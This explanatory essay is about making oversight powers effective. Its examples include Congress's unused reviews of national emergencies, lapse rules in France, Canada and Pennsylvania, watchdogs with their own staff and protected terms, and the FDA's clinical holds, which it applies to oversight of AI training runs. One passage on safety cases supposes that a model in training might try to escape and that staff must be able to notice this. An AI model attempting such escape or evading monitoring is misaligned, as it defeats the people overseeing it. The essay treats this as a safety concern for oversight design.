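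A president who declares a national emergency gains special powers under many other statutes. In the 1970s a Senate committee counted 470 provisions granting such powers and found four old emergencies still in force, including one that President Truman had declared in 1950. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set limits on new ones. An emergency now expires after a year unless the president renews it. While it is in force, both houses of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it at least every six months.

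The Act also gives members a way to seek a vote when leaders are reluctant to hold one. Once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, a committee has 15 days to report it, and the full house should vote within three days after that. Romano Mazzoli, a congressman who supported the bill, said Congress was "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to face the subject.

The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress rarely did so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, who had helped to design the Act, reviewed the emergency over Iran twice in 1980 and left it in place. The Service found no public record of another review until 2005. Congress now treats the duty as optional, so members can force a vote every six months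 but nobody has to hold one.

Congress faced no penalty for neglecting its duty to consider ending each emergency every six months, and the emergencies continued whether or not it met. Obeying the rule might not have achieved much either. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports more than 40 emergencies in force, which would mean more than 80 votes a year in each house. Many of these emergencies support foreign sanctions that few members want to lift, so most of the votes would probably have become a formality.

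The 2005 case is the best sign that the procedure can work without a vote. After Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush used an emergency proclamation to suspend minimum pay rules for federal construction work in the damaged areas. On 20 October, House Democrat George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency. Bush revoked the proclamation on 3 November, a day before the committee's 15 days ran out. Some Republicans had also objected to the proclamation, so the deadline may not have been decisive.

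### How House leaders stopped the clock

Each house can change its own procedures, and leaders of both parties have used this freedom to avoid votes. Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025) describes how House Democrats switched off the fast procedure twice in 2021 to block votes on the Covid-19 emergency. In March 2025, to protect President Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, House Republicans declared that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" under the Act, so the committee's 15 days would never run out. They passed similar clauses in April and September, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

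In February 2026 three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension of the block on tariff votes. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports that one of them, Kevin Kiley, objected that his leaders were trying to "smuggle in unrelated provisions". The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. Nobody knows whether the same majority existed a year earlier, because the leaders had prevented a vote.

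### How many votes it takes

The 1976 Act let the two houses end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which the president can't veto. After the Supreme Court outlawed legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which he can veto. If every member votes, a president who wants to keep an emergency needs the following support:

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Support the president needs |
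|---|---|---|
| Original 1976 Act | Emergency continues | Half of either house |
| Since 1985 | Emergency continues | Just over a third of either house |
| Emergency lapses without approval | Emergency ends | A majority in both houses |

In 2019 both houses of Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither attempt to override him reached two thirds. Under the original Act, before the 1985 change, either resolution would have ended the emergency.

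By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Only one had become law, ending the Covid-19 emergency in 2023. President Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, having already announced that the emergency would end a month later.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "retrieving a lost power is no easy business in our constitutional order". A president can veto any law that would take a power back. Gorsuch concluded that courts should demand clear wording before they find that Congress gave a major power away.

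An expected veto also discourages members from trying, so Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions works against the overseer in this case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* describes Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs but voted to keep them because they saw no reason to risk their careers on a resolution that Trump would veto.

Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026), in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, reply that Congress has other ways to take power back. In 2011 it used a spending bill to restrict President Obama's transfers of prisoners from Guantanamo Bay, and he signed the bill to avoid a gap in funding. In 2025 it repealed two old authorisations for war with Iraq as part of a defence bill. But Congress attached both measures to bills that the president had other reasons to sign, and a president has no such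 reason to sign a resolution that only ends an emergency he declared.

Others blame Congress for neglecting the power while it had it. Soren Dayton, who has campaigned for reform, told a House subcommittee in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* (2023) that the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling had broken the system. By 2025 he had changed his mind, and wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that the real problem was Congress's failure to use its veto before the ruling.

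The dates give Dayton some support. For almost seven years a simple majority in each house could have ended an emergency, and no public record shows that either house tried. But presidents declared few emergencies in those years, and the main one, over the American hostages in Iran, had wide support. Members who agree with a president aren't neglecting anything when they let his emergency stand. The 2019 votes support Gorsuch, and they are better evidence because a majority did want to act.

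Restoring the old wording alone wouldn't solve the problem. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 still contains a provision allowing Congress to order troops home by concurrent resolution. Both houses passed a measure against the war in Iran earlier in 2026, but the administration called it non-binding and ignored it, according to *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026). The Senate rejected another measure by 51 votes to 48 in November. Senator Thom Tillis, who had backed an earlier attempt, called this one "just a statement from Congress" in CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

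### Emergencies that lapse without approval

A bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A Senate committee backed a bill with this rule in 2024, but the full Senate never considered it. Its sponsor, Rand Paul, told Roll Call that the idea tends to appeal to whichever party doesn't hold the presidency. Representative Chip Roy's latest version (U.S. House of Representatives, *ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026) dates from June. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start passing such limits now. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could veto this bill too.

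France already has a rule like this. A state of emergency there can last more than 12 days only if parliament passes a law to extend it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended the emergency five more times. By the time it ended in November 2017, a new law had made versions of some of the emergency powers permanent. The government had to defend each extension in public, but parliament never refused one.

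In Canada a similar rule may have had more effect. Either house of parliament can end an emergency by voting against it. In February 2022 the government declared one to clear truck drivers' protests from Ottawa, and the House of Commons approved it by 185 votes to 151. Two days later, while the Senate was still debating, the government ended the emergency. Ministers said the danger had passed, which was at least partly true, since the police had cleared the streets. The government may also have doubted that it would win the Senate vote.

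In 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's Covid-19 emergency, but the state's highest court ruled that he could veto the resolution, much as the US Supreme Court had reasoned in 1983. In May 2021 voters reversed the default by amending the state constitution. Emergencies now end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's consent. The legislature ended the Covid-19 emergency within weeks. That August an emergency over opioid deaths, which the governor had renewed since 2018, lapsed when legislative leaders declined to extend it.

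The new default gave Pennsylvania's legislature more power, but it didn't guarantee careful review, since the opioid emergency ended without a vote on its merits. A governor may try to avoid a time limit by declaring the same emergency again. Wisconsin's governor did this during the pandemic, until the state's supreme court stopped him in a 4–3 ruling in 2021.

On this evidence, a lapse rule works best when the legislature and the executive disagree. When nearly everyone supports a state of emergency, as in France, renewal becomes routine.

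### A right to open cases

A default rule has no effect on a case that never reaches the reviewers. If a body like the American pathogen group had the right to open cases itself, it would not have to wait for referrals.

The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, has a watchdog that can open cases without a complaint, though it mostly responds to complaints from people whom the loans affect. In 2012 its head used this power to investigate a $30 million loan to Dinant, a palm oil company in Honduras. Dozens of people had died in land conflicts near Dinant's plantations, so local people had good reason to be afraid to complain. The audit found that the corporation's staff had underestimated the risks and failed to follow its own rules. The corporation at first disputed some of the findings, then admitted failings and drew up a new plan.

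By then the lender had already paid out half the loan, and the watchdog had no power to get it back. The strongest objection to letting a watchdog pick its own targets is that it can pick them for bad reasons, such as publicity or a grudge. Publishing the criteria for choosing cases would help. So would random selection, though it would waste effort on harmless projects.

### Staff and access to information

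Reviewers who depend on the proposer for information need a way to check it. The US surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, who has his own investigators and can demand the department's records, later examined the applications. His staff reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions, and the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent more.

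His office then checked 29 other applications. The FBI had no supporting file for four of them, and the investigators found apparent errors or unsupported statements in each of the other 25. The Justice Department later said that nearly all of these errors made no difference to the result.

Thorough checking is slow. The report on Page came more than two years after the surveillance ended, and no court could spend that long on every application. A small permanent staff that checks a random sample in depth is more realistic. Applicants might take more care with every application if they didn't know which ones the staff would check.

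### Published decisions with reasons

Outsiders know too little about OpenAI's two formal delays to judge their effect. If a body publishes its decisions and reasons, others can see whether its power still works. Critics often object that publication makes members less candid.

In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that staff had kept nearly complete records of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that less experienced members became more conformist but also prepared better. The three researchers thought the better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

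Members became less candid because what each of them said was published. An oversight body can publish its decision, its reasons and the number of dissenters while keeping the discussion private. An AI company would still need to remove details that could help hackers or competitors, and someone outside the company should check what it removes.

### Protected terms

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. He could not dismiss Gene Dodaro, the comptroller general and head of the Government Accountability Office, because only Congress can remove a comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. During 2025 Dodaro's office ruled several times that the administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had told it to spend. Dodaro stayed until his term ended that December.

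The protection seems to have worked, since Dodaro kept criticising the administration in a year when it dismissed many other overseers. The rulings were less well protected, and the administration disputed them.

The best argument against protected terms is the accountability argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, though it applies less strongly to an auditor than to someone who can stop a project. Fifteen years is also a long time to keep someone who turns out to be lazy or wrong. A body with a veto could have shorter, non-renewable terms, so that its members have no reason to please anyone in the hope of being reappointed.

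### Small powers that cost little to use

A body may leave a drastic power unused even when it has serious doubts. Suppose a safety board values preventing a disaster at 50, and counts refusing a project as a loss of 10 and a two-week delay for more tests as a loss of 1. If either step would prevent the disaster, refusing is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20 percent, but a delay is worthwhile when it is above 2 percent. A board that could only refuse would let every project with a risk between 2 and 20 percent go ahead.

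The US Food and Drug Administration has a power of this kind, the "clinical hold". A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the agency orders a hold, and the agency can also order one once a trial is under way. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide after a volunteer in Britain fell ill. British regulators let the trial there resume within a week, but the American one stayed on hold until 23 October. The agency could thus delay an important product during a race between companies without rejecting it.

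Delaying a vaccine that works can lead to deaths, and a regulator usually gets more blame for a harmful drug than for a late one. If a body loses almost nothing by ordering delays, it may order too many, and a series of short delays can stop a project just as a veto would. The rules could limit each delay to a few weeks and require new evidence before the body orders another.

### Safety cases before training continues

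OpenAI said in September 2026 that training runs for the most advanced models should not continue without a safety case. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

Applying it to training requires a different argument, because the developer can't yet show how an unfinished model will behave in use. The developer would have to argue instead that the model can't escape, that staff would notice if it tried, and that certain test results would stop the run.

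OpenAI has shown that it can halt training. Its pause in August covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to restart.

### Who would judge the safety case?

Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries, and much depends on who reads them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases. An operator can't run a platform until a government regulator accepts its case.

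BAE Systems wrote the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, and a team at the Ministry of Defence accepted it. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers because the people involved, including the independent adviser, assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

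An AI developer's own managers would be poor judges, since they would be judging their own work. OpenAI's safety committee is more independent but relies heavily on the company's staff. METR and the other embedded assessors have the expertise and good access to the evidence, but can't stop a training run. The European Commission can restrict a model on the EU market, though it would need many more specialists to follow training daily. The Illinois auditors will check only compliance.

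The best available arrangement is probably for embedded assessors to examine the case and publish their opinion, and for a public regulator to decide. A national law could set this up. OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. The law would also need a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. If the run may continue, a busy or timid regulator will approve it by failing to act. Requiring the run to stop gives the developer a strong reason to supply clear evidence early, but a slow regulator could then cost it a great deal of money.

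Fixed checkpoints would reduce that cost. Suppose a run costs $1 billion over 100 days, and the regulator can pause it for three days at each of four checkpoints. If a paused day costs as much as a working one, using every pause would add $120 million, or 12 percent. That is a lot of money, but far less than the cost of abandoning the run, so the regulator could justify a pause when it had only moderate doubts. The developer would object that competitors abroad face no such pauses, but seeking international agreement would be a better response to that problem than letting developers judge themselves.

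*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five questions for a company that wants such a board: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper offers options rather than a single design, which makes sense because companies differ, but this also lets a company choose the weakest option every time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three company policies that expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

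Without waiting for a law, a company that wanted an effective board could let it open its own cases and impose short delays, give it staff, publish its reasons and protect its members. The company could also promise not to train further without the board's approval. But managers could withdraw that promise when a delay became expensive, unless it was in a contract or charter that the company couldn't change alone.
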